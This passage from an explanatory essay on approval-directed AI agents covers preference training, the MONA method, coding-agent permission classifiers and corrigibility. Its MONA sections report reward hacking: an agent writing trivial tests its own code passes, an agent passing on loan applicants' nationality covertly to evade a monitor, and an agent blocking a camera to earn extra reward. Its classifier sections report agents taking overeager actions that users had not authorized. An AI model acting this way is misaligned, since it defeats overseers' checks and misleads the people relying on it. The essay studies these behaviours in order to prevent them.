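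Both methods need about *C* comparisons before they can learn much. After that, the online policy generates responses closer to the ideal ones, so its coverage improves and the next batch of comparisons is more informative. The offline policy keeps learning from the starting policy's responses. The offline limit applies to any method that uses only comparisons of those responses.

Kim and colleagues assume a simple kind of policy. They also assume that the judgments always reflect the true preferences, apart from the randomness in their model of choice. If Hugh's judgments are systematically wrong, an agent trained online will efficiently learn his mistakes. Still, their experiments with language models support the theory. Online DPO outperformed offline DPO and kept improving from round to round.

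However, the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online training still can't teach a policy much about good responses it rarely produces.

### Experiments with the same approvals

In other experiments, the overseer gives no new judgments. Researchers train a reward model on the log, then use it to score responses that the policy generates during training. In the offline alternative, they train the policy directly on the log. Both methods use the same human judgments, so the comparison shows whether training with an explicit predictor produces a better policy than direct training.

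Tang, Guo and colleagues ran this comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), using four datasets that covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A "gold" model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human judges. The policies and the preference models that guided online training had 770 million parameters each. Online and offline training used the same loss function.

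Online training generally gave better results for the same distance from the starting policy, and its best results were better on all four datasets. The advantage was largest for summarization and helpfulness. Both methods eventually overoptimized.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) controlled the comparison even more tightly. They trained language models to summarize posts, using DPO for both the offline and online versions. The reward model had nearly the same architecture as the policy and started from the same trained model. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair.

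With GPT-4o judging the summaries, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. Online training also improved a policy already trained on the log with offline DPO, without any new human judgments.

This is strange, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the log it learned from. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods would produce the same policy if optimization were perfect and the reward model and the policy could represent exactly the same reward functions. The theorem holds regardless of the data's coverage or quantity, so something about real training must violate its assumptions.

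### Why does the predictor help?

Coverage could explain why the log did worse, since an online policy learns from a greater variety of responses than the log contains. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every response that an online policy generated in training, along with the preference model's judgments, then shuffling these examples and using them for offline training. The shuffled log had the same coverage as online training, but on three of the four datasets it worked little better than the original log. On the fourth, the chat dataset, it came much closer to the online results.

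The order of the examples seems to matter, because a lot of shuffling did harm, though a little did not. In the original order, each response came from the policy as it was at that moment.

High-quality responses were not enough to make a log useful. Tang and colleagues also created a log from the responses of a fully trained online policy, which were very good, and had the gold model judge them. Offline training on this log barely improved the starting policy. Training on a log of responses similar to those the starting policy would write did help.

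These results count against coverage as the whole explanation, but they fit the idea that coverage of the current policy's behavior is what matters. In Kim and colleagues' theory, coverage also changes during training. But the theory can't fully explain these experiments, because it assumes that each round brings new information about the true preferences, and here a model trained on the old log made all the new judgments.

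Tang and colleagues also found that offline policies identified the preferred response in the log with 60% to 70% accuracy, better than online policies, but wrote worse responses. Offline training made the preferred responses in the log less likely, which can still satisfy its objective if the rejected responses become even less likely. Arthur could therefore learn to tell Hugh's favourite replies from the others without learning to write them.

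Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Gave both methods the same number of steps | The gap remained |
| Online training stays closer to the starting policy | Used the same penalty for both methods | The gap remained |
| Extra examples make a good policy easier to find | Nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training | Almost no improvement |
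| Reward models learn from more varied data | Trained all models on responses from a single policy | Online training still helped |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | Used different kinds of reward model to pick the best of *N* responses | They did, but they also judged familiar responses better |

None of these tests completely rules out an explanation. For example, Yuda Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that offline methods need better coverage to stay close to the starting policy, and Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap.

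Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for good summaries from limited data. Online training then only has to search the policies that do well by that rule, while offline training has to search all possible policies. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose between summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

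If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is about as hard as writing. Experiments on two such tasks tested this. When the summaries were only two words long, online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. When the score depended on how closely a summary matched the wording of a particular reference summary, online training didn't help at all. In that case, a judge that knew the reference summary could have written it out.

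This is the best-supported explanation so far, although most of the evidence comes from a single task, summarization. If it is correct, how much a predictor helps at the refund desk depends on Arthur's job. Choosing between four actions resembles the two-word task, so engineers could probably train a policy directly on the log and lose little. Writing a good reply is harder than recognizing one, so a predictor would probably help more if Arthur's job is to write replies.

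### When the log does better

A predictor trained on a log is useful only while it judges the policy's new responses accurately. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* uses preference labels from a weak language model to train a stronger one.

This 2026 paper reports that the method works well offline but warns that it may do worse online unless engineers keep updating the reward model. The weak model learned from logged responses, which differ from the stronger model's own.

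A log can also contain better work than the agent can produce. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compares training methods for a model that generates images. Online DPO beat offline DPO, as in the language experiments. But supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only the preferred images, worked better with logged images because they were generally better than the ones the model generated quickly during training. If experienced staff wrote the replies in Arthur's log, imitating the ones Hugh approved could be a better start than learning from Arthur's own first attempts.

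Engineers can also plan a log to have good coverage instead of accepting whatever the old system did. Kim and colleagues propose a method in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed mixture of prompts and responses. Engineers choose the mixture before training so that the judgments provide as much information as possible about every kind of response. In theory, this removes the dependence on the starting policy's coverage, and two rounds of training are enough. Hugh would still have to judge both batches, and the second can't be put together until Arthur has learned from the first.

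## What happens when the options are compared in practice?

The experiments on logs and predictors scored single responses. An agent that takes several steps can also use an early step to set up an undeserved reward for a later one. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking when the reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would produce it alone.

MONA removes the incentive for such plans by replacing later rewards with the overseer's approval. It cuts each recorded run into single steps and trains the agent on each step separately. The agent doesn't have to predict the overseer, though the overseer still has to predict how useful a step will be later.

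### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards in the two language-model settings, so any difference came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In one setting, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A frozen copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program then earned a reward for each of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. (The prompt told the agent that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have started out too good for training to improve it.)

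After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another setting, the agent summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. A frozen language model penalized summaries that referred to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues rigged the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Looking at an applicant's income and expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can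 average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The ordinary agent scored above this limit and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to pass on the applicant's nationality without stating it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

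The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes that the agent can push into a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and earn almost twice as much.

For this setting, Farquhar and colleagues worked out a policy that pushes in one box and stops, and used the score it would go on to get from each position as the approval. An agent that looked only one step ahead learned the intended behaviour, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. Training with MONA also corrected an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the trick.

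### How much did the approval contribute?

Fixed oracles, not humans, supplied the approval in all three experimental settings. The oracles were two frozen language models and a table of calculated values. An agent can therefore learn from approval over several steps without a predictor trained on a particular overseer's ratings, at least when a fixed oracle can judge each step.

The oracles didn't have to be very good. The one that rated tests ignored an obvious flaw, and the loan monitor checked for only one thing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's scoring, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still kept nationality out of its summaries while using it to make decisions. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

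The Camera Dropbox experiments separated the effect of approval from the effect of looking only one step ahead. Agents with no approval had to look further ahead to learn the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval, so a bad source of approval can be worse for safety than none. The results suggest that looking only one step ahead provides most of the safety and that approval makes the agent competent.

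MONA doesn't address tricks that earn reward within a single step, such as a reply that merely looks honest. So engineers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge as a whole.

### Which kinds of approval bring hacking back?

Suppose the overseer lets the agent finish the task, adds up the later rewards and reports the total as approval:

$$r^A(s_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

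The immediate reward plus this approval equals what ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes. The agent still trains on one step at a time, but the approval for that step now includes the payoff from the whole plan.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Where the approval comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Excludes plans they couldn't carry out |
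| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Excludes plans they can't see the point of |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the prediction | May foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent may nudge them into completing a hack |
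| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Discourages only hacks that don't work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

If Hugh approves a refund because he expects it to help the customer and the shop, he is using the second method. Scoring refunds by repeat purchases would instead make approval depend on outcomes, as in the last row.

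Farquhar and colleagues tested an intermediate case with the loan applications. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and its score became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that didn't state the applicant's nationality but still led the frozen model to use it, even though the agent was no longer cooperating with its own future self. Freezing an oracle therefore isn't enough if its rating depends on how things turn out.

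Even "ideal" approval can lead to unwanted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy, so looking one step ahead need not reduce performance. But "best" here means best by the measured reward, and in Camera Dropbox the policy with the highest measured reward blocks the camera. The approval in their experiment worked because it came from a policy that the designers endorsed.

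A similar theorem covers approval based on an imperfect expert. The MONA agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward, because at every step it can choose the expert's action or a better one. If Hugh can estimate how well things would go with him taking over after each of Arthur's actions, Arthur can do better than copying Hugh.

### Replacing the exact approval with a learned predictor

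The table of values in Camera Dropbox gives exact approval, which a real overseer can't provide. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the table with a learned predictor made of two simple classifiers, trained on samples of the agent's moves. Both classifiers took the time step, the position and the move as inputs. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

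| Training method | Hacked | Behaved as intended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The figures for the first two methods come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The last row is Heath's own result. It uses a calibrated predictor, whose probabilities he adjusted to match how often events happened. He also built a noisy version of the exact approval, a deliberately wrong version and an uncalibrated predictor, but doesn't give separate rates for them. Heavy hacking did not return with any of the learned versions.

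An agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack, as Heath points out, so the table doesn't show that a learned predictor keeps the agent safe. His best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and its predictor learned from only 512 examples. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or start blocking the camera. Most configurations were also run only once. A fairer test of whether the predictor makes the agent less useful would give exact approval the same 1,536 steps, which would separate the predictor's effect from that of the short training.

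A small grid world is useful for this kind of test because everyone agrees on the right answer. While both boxes are on the 4 × 4 board, there are only 1,680 ways to arrange the agent and boxes, so a table can hold the correct approval for every position and researchers can measure a predictor's errors exactly. But Heath's classifiers predict whether a run will end well, not what a person would think of a move, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that a machine can predict Hugh's considered ratings.

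### Three sources of approval in a coding agent

Coding agents have real users whose approval matters, and developers have tried all three substitutes for those users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code combines them:

- **Fixed rules** allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
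- **Remembered approvals** allow commands that the user has already accepted in general, by writing a rule or by clicking "don't ask again".
- **A classifier** judges everything else, including most shell commands, and blocks those it considers dangerous or unauthorized.

When the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. Auto mode is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

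OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automatic reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that by default it reviews only requests to go beyond the agent's workspace. Inside the workspace, Codex relies on a fixed boundary instead of the rules and classifier that Anthropic uses.

Remembered approvals are the closest thing here to an approval log. A single click covers very little because the next command will probably be slightly different, so users tend to broaden their approvals. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. Auto mode ignores rules this broad because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier.

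Anthropic doesn't treat a remembered approval as good evidence that the user would approve of the next command. The user may have thought about the rule when they wrote it, but they hadn't seen the commands it would later allow.

### Does a click record a considered rating?

Anthropic's paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than its classifier did, and their refusals added little information because they rarely caught dangers that the classifier missed. Testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier stopped 800 that testers allowed. Both missed another 110.

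A rough calculation shows how little a click can reveal. Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous, that people approve 86.4% of those, as the testers did, and that they approve 97% of safe ones, which is the overall approval rate among Claude Code users. Out of 10,000 commands:

| | Dangerous commands allowed | Safe commands allowed | Dangerous share of allowed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 9,900 | 1.00% |
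| A person clicks | 86 | 9,603 | 0.89% |
| The classifier decides | 11 | 9,860 | 0.11% |

A command is almost as likely to be dangerous after a person approves it as before. The classifier's row combines the 89% from the same experiment with a separate measurement, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. These numbers come from different groups of people and commands, so they are only an illustration.

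Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and a language model graded the harm.

A log of clicks on permission prompts is a poor source of considered ratings, and a predictor trained on it would mostly learn to predict approval. But these results don't show that people are bad judges. The testers gave their ratings in the middle of other work, when nearly every earlier prompt had been harmless. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people judge more carefully when there is more to think about.

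Better labels are scarce. Anthropic tested its classifier on only 52 real mistakes, compared with 10,000 actions from ordinary traffic. The 52 were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. They are closer to considered ratings because somebody had a reason to object.

### Errors in both directions

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter leans towards blocking, and the model then reasons carefully about anything the filter flags.

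| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 real examples, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier may mistake this for permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

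*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests that left the target or scope unclear. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites the result as a miss rate of up to 81%, with 36.8% of actions never reaching the classifier. According to a secondary summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized and blocked 22 of 111 that didn't.

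Ji and colleagues chose requests that were hard to interpret, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They show that the error rate depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

The fixed rules also caused many of the misses. The classifier reviewed 160 of the 253 actions and missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones among them. Since it made all 27 correct blocks, it must have reviewed 91 unauthorized actions and missed 64. The rules allowed the other 51 missed actions without sending them to the classifier. A better predictor of what users want could have stopped these only if it also reviewed actions that the rules allow.

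Fixed rules can also block too much. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 runs in which a system that checks agents against written rules raised a false alarm. A person would have immediately understood 16 of these cases. In 15, the user had authorized a recipient in ordinary language, but the allow-list didn't use what the user had written. In the other, an agent had a good reason to repeat a call but triggered a rule meant for agents that get stuck.

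### Is permission the same as approval?

Anthropic describes its classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". According to Anthropic, the classifier is Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, with written instructions to check an action against a list of dangers and then decide whether the user authorized it. It doesn't estimate a considered rating. Like a person answering a permission prompt, it only allows or blocks an action that the agent has already chosen. So even a perfect permission classifier could let Arthur refund the lamp when Hugh would rather Arthur had asked.

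An agent can also lack permission for something its user would approve of. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tries to delete several abandoned copies of the code from a shared server. The user might be delighted, but Anthropic's classifier is supposed to block the deletion because the request was vague and the deletion can't be undone. Its instructions are to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This makes sense for a safeguard, but it is different from predicting what the user would endorse.

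The classifier does need some understanding of the user. Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's actions, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages allow the classifier to distinguish a dangerous action from a requested one. It can use them without a model trained on that user's past approvals, because a general language model can already infer what people usually mean.

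### Knowing the user or knowing the action

An approver can also fail because it doesn't know what a command will do. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the user's request and the command were the same, but the command ran different code. In one task the code was harmless, and in the other it also deleted or overwrote a file the user needed.

Approvers that read only text could hardly tell the two apart. With no approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A rule-based checker reduced this to 69.6%, and Claude Code's auto mode, using an OpenAI model as its classifier, reduced it to 62.7%.

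Wu and colleagues then built an approver that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, looks at what changed, and either keeps the result or restores the original. They also varied what the approver could see:

| What the approver sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
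| The full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

When the approver had the full conversation, predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it left the approver so unsure that it blocked most of the harmless tasks too. An approver that saw the effects did very well even without seeing anything the user had said. It didn't have to predict a particular user's wishes, because almost nobody wants a routine command to destroy their files. Each system ran each task only once, so the difference between 7.8% and 1.0% may be partly chance.

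On a broader set of 682 tasks, the full approver reduced harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, compared with 14.8% for auto mode. The improvement was smaller than on the paired tasks, where the harm was always a damaged file. The broader set also includes leaked information and weakened security controls, and whether these count as harm depends more on what the user asked for.

In MONA, approval mustn't depend on outcomes. Wu and colleagues had the approver judge each command by its effects, but they didn't train the agent on the verdicts, so it had no training incentive to produce effects that merely looked good. The approver also saw only each command's effects, not the result of the whole task. If engineers trained an agent on these verdicts, the immediate effects of one command could count as part of MONA's immediate reward, but rating the command by how the finished project turned out would bring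 back the incentive that MONA removes.

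## What can an agent no longer do without a predictor?

An approver that sees a command's effects can catch a deleted file without knowing much about the user. Arthur's job at the refund desk depends more on what Hugh in particular would think.

The table compares six abilities that a good predictor gives Arthur. A fixed oracle here means a lookup table, a rulebook or a checking program. It excludes a frozen reward model, which is itself a predictor. Similarly, Arthur replays the log without using a model trained on it.

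| Ability | With a fixed oracle | With a replayed log |
|---|---|---|
| Acting well in new situations | Weakened | Removed |
| Ranking many options quickly | Kept for the options it covers | Weakened |
| Matching considered ratings when only quick ones exist | Removed | Removed |
| Following an overseer whose views change | Weakened | Weakened |
| Knowing when to ask | Weakened | Weakened |
| Telling the overseer what he would want to know | Weakened | Removed |

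### New situations

A rule can apply to a situation that nobody has thought of. "Refund any item under $50" covers products the shop doesn't sell yet, although Hugh might disagree with the result. A log has no entry for a new situation, so Arthur has nothing to replay.

New situations also become more common as the agent gets more capable. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski imagines teaching a system to build bridges by training a classifier to recognize successful bridge-building. The system could fool the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The trainers could add that trick to the classifier's examples of failure, but they couldn't think of every trick in advance, especially if the system kept learning while the classifier stayed the same.

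A predictor lets Hugh postpone decisions that he would have to make early with a table. In 2014, Christiano counted this among the main advantages of approval-direction, because nobody has to decide how to handle an unforeseen situation until it arises. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he applies the same reasoning to deeper design choices, such as how an agent should treat very small probabilities. If the designers' best theory implies that Arthur should do something repugnant, Hugh will predictably rate that action low and Arthur won't take it, whereas a table filled in according to the theory would contain the mistake.

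### Ranking many options

A fixed oracle can rank options at least as quickly as a predictor, since looking up a number takes almost no time. But many oracles only sort options into acceptable and unacceptable. If Arthur drafts 500 replies and 400 of them state the correct refund, a program that checks the amount ranks those 400 equally, even though Hugh would find some of them rude.

A log helps less, because it usually contains a rating for only one of the options.

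### Considered ratings from quick ones

Suppose Hugh gives ten-second ratings to 5,000 requests, which takes him about 14 hours. He then spends five minutes each on 200 of them, which takes another 17 hours. Those 200 include 50 late claims that he had refused at a glance, and he reverses 30 of these refusals after reading the courier's records.

A predictor can learn from the 200 comparisons that Hugh's first reaction to late claims is usually wrong. An agent that replays his quick ratings would refuse every such claim and be wrong 60% of the time. Engineers could add a rule that reverses quick refusals of late claims, but they would have derived it from the same comparisons, so the rule would itself be a very simple predictor of Hugh.

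So neither substitute can turn quick ratings into considered ones without some prediction. An oracle can do without prediction only if Hugh fills it with considered ratings, which take him five minutes each.

### An overseer who changes his mind

Rules are easy to update. If Hugh decides to give customers 60 days to report a broken item instead of 30, he changes one number and Arthur follows the new policy immediately. A general change of attitude is harder to enter. If Hugh becomes more lenient and this affects 1% of the 4,194,304 ratings in his table, revising them would take him almost 3,500 hours, even if he knew which ones to change.

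A log adapts only as new verdicts arrive. Suppose Hugh reviews five late claims a day. He used to approve refunds for 20% of them, but for the last ten days he has approved 80%. A year's log contains 1,775 old verdicts and 50 new ones, so the average approval rate is still only 22%. Engineers could discard the old verdicts, but an estimate from the remaining 50 would have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

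A predictor can use other evidence. If Hugh writes to his staff that he has been too hard on late claims, a predictor that understands English can revise its estimates the same day. A frozen predictor can use the message only if Arthur includes it in the description of each new request.

Following every change isn't always desirable either. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes describes a dilemma for an AI system that learns what is good from human labels:

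- **If the labels keep updating the system,** new technologies or other changes eventually bring it into situations where the labels no longer match what people intended.
- **If the updates stop,** the world and the system's understanding of it keep changing, so the old lessons lose their original meaning.

A fixed oracle commits Hugh to the second option. Suppose refunds in his table depend on whether a lamp broke in transit, and the shop starts selling lamps that stop working after a faulty software update. The question of whether a lamp broke in transit still has an answer, but that answer no longer separates the customers Hugh would refund from the ones he wouldn't.

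Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns roughly as a human brain does, and he finds both options intuitively unacceptable. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating, because people already live with that problem. Christiano is more comfortable with an overseer who changes. His 2014 essay argues that Hugh's values can stay the same while Hugh becomes wiser, and that an approval-directed agent should welcome this.

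### When should Arthur ask?

Suppose Hugh would endorse exactly one of two actions, refund and refuse. The endorsed action is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability that he would endorse the refund. If Arthur acts now, it does best by taking the more likely action, so

$$V_{\text{act}} = \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

If Arthur asks, Hugh investigates and Arthur does what he endorses. This is worth 1 minus a cost *c*, which covers Hugh's time and the customer's wait:

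$$V_{\text{ask}} = 1 - c$$

Arthur should therefore ask when

$$c < 1 - \max(p,\, 1-p) = \min(p,\, 1-p)$$

The right-hand side is the probability that Arthur's best guess is wrong. If Arthur gives refund a probability of 0.6, acting now is worth 0.6, so asking is better if it reduces the value of a correct action by less than 0.4. If the probability is 0.95, the reduction must be less than 0.05. If asking reduces the value from 1 to 0.9, Arthur should ask in the first case, because 0.9 is more than 0.6, and pay the refund in the second, because 0.95 is more than 0.9.

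For the broken lamp, asking scores 0.2 lower than getting the decision right without asking, and a mistake scores 0.8 lower. Dividing 0.2 by 0.8 gives a 25% chance of a mistake, which matches the earlier switching point of a 75% chance of being right.

### Asking without beliefs about the answer

Now suppose Arthur has no beliefs about what Hugh would endorse, only a table or log that doesn't cover two new requests. Hugh would endorse a refund with probability 0.6 for the first and 0.95 for the second, but Arthur has to treat them the same way because both are unlisted. If asking Hugh subtracts 0.1 from the value of a request, asking about both is worth 0.9 on average, and refunding both without asking is worth 0.775. Asking about only the first and refunding the other would be worth 0.925. Arthur can't reach that average by asking at random, because any random mixture falls between 0.775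 and 0.9.

A policy trained on Hugh's scores could learn to ask only about the uncertain one, but to the extent that it did, it would be implicitly predicting Hugh's scores.

With a table, Arthur can still ask when it is unsure what happened to the lamp, but it can no longer notice when the facts are clear and Hugh's verdict is not.

A predictor that outputs only an average may not give Arthur enough information to decide whether to ask Hugh. An expected rating of 0.6 for a refund could mean a 60% chance that Hugh would rate it 1 and a 40% chance that he would rate it 0, or it could mean that he would certainly rate it 0.6 and a refusal 0.4. In the second case, asking would waste Hugh's time because his answer wouldn't change what Arthur does. Arthur's original rule handles this by treating "ask Hugh" as an action with its own predicted rating, but then the predictor has to get that rating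 right.

The calculation also depends on Arthur's confidence being justified, since an overconfident Arthur won't ask when it should. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano says "responsible self-doubt", or how a reasoner can recognize that its own reasoning may be flawed, is still an open question. Approval-direction leaves that problem to the overseer.

### Ask whenever the case is unlisted

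Engineers could tell Arthur to ask Hugh about every request that its table or log doesn't cover. Suppose the table or log covers 90% of the 10,000 daily requests, which leaves 1,000. Hugh would endorse a refund with probability 0.6 for 100 of these and 0.95 for the other 900, and asking carries a penalty of 0.1.

| Rule for unlisted requests | Questions a day | Hugh's hours a day | Average value |
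|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 1,000 | 83 | 0.900 |
| Always refund | 0 | 0 | 0.915 |
| Ask only when an error is likely enough | 100 | 8.3 | 0.945 |

In this example, always asking is worse than never asking, because 900 of the questions are worth less than the cost of asking them. Answering them all would also take more than ten people. If Hugh worked alone and answered 96 a day, the queue would grow by 904 customers every day, and the cost of asking would rise well above 0.1.

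The rule works better when requests repeat. If the 1,000 unlisted requests belonged to 1,000 kinds that came up every day, Hugh could add an answer for each kind in eleven days, and the questions would stop. But if Arthur has to match each customer's full message, almost every request will stay unlisted however long Hugh works.

The rule can also lead Arthur to ask too little, because an unusual request, such as the one about the electric shock, may match a listed case.

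### Leaving Hugh in charge

Asking is one of several ways Arthur can help Hugh oversee it. Researchers often call an AI system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano uses the word more broadly, for a system that helps its overseer find and fix the system's mistakes, stay informed, clarify his preferences, make better decisions and keep effective control of his resources.

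Christiano expects an agent like Arthur to do these things because Hugh wants them done. When Hugh presses the off button, for example, Arthur stops because Hugh would prefer that, so engineers don't have to design a special incentive for stopping.

These behaviours require very different amounts of knowledge about Hugh:

| Behaviour | What Arthur needs to know | Crude substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping on request | That Hugh wants the off button to work | A rule to stop |
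| Leaving Hugh in control | What kinds of action take control away | A list of forbidden actions |
| Asking | How likely Hugh is to reject Arthur's best guess | Asking about every unlisted case |
| Informing | What Hugh knows, cares about and might misunderstand | Reporting listed events |
| Clarifying preferences | Where Hugh's views are unsettled or conflict | A standard questionnaire |

Christiano argues that an agent doesn't need a very accurate model of someone to predict that he wants the off button to work or that he doesn't want to be lied to. Christiano also remarked earlier that a weak system could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of losing control. That generalization also applies to nearly everyone, so an engineer could write it into a rulebook without studying Hugh.

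An agent that followed a rulebook instead of predicting its overseer could miss exceptions the overseer would want. Suppose Hugh presses the off button just after Arthur has cancelled a customer's order but before it has returned the money. Hugh might prefer Arthur to finish, but a rule to stop immediately would leave the customer with neither the lamp nor the money. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano allows that an overseer might make reasonable exceptions for extreme cases in which the AI has good information. Hugh may still prefer the simple rule, because he can finish one refund himself and an off button that sometimes doesn't work is much less useful.

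A list of forbidden actions also can't cover every way of taking control from Hugh. Arthur could leave Hugh's password and log alone but send him so many routine reports that he stops reading them. To recognize this as a loss of control, Arthur would need to understand how people's attention works, though not much about Hugh himself.

Christiano thinks this kind of recognition is fairly easy. If Arthur is considering an action precisely because it would manipulate Hugh, it shouldn't be hard to predict that Hugh would object. Christiano reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests this looks easy only from a human point of view. He answers that judging whether a plan misleads someone is objectively easy compared with inventing a strategically deceptive plan. This is plausible when the plan comes with an accurate description, but Arthur might mislead Hugh by accident. Christiano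 also sets aside whether the learned predictor remains reliable outside its training conditions.

### Telling Hugh what he would want to know

Arthur might notice that nearly all the broken lamps passed through one depot, or that a customer it is about to refuse writes for a national newspaper. Whether Arthur should tell Hugh depends on what Hugh already knows and what he could do about it. With a rule, Arthur can report only the events that somebody thought to list, such as an injury. A log of refund decisions doesn't contain Hugh's verdicts on reports that Arthur never sent.

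Reporting everything is no substitute. If Hugh spent ten seconds on each of 10,000 daily reports, he would need 28 hours a day.

A predictor can choose among reports, but its choice depends heavily on what it predicts. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* includes a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, both representing Byrnes. The pessimist argues that an AI motivated by immediate approval will tell people what they want to hear, and that one motivated by eventual approval will brainwash them. Even an AI that wants to be helpful in the ordinary sense might not press an important point, because people don't usually think it is kind to keep telling someone he's wrong.

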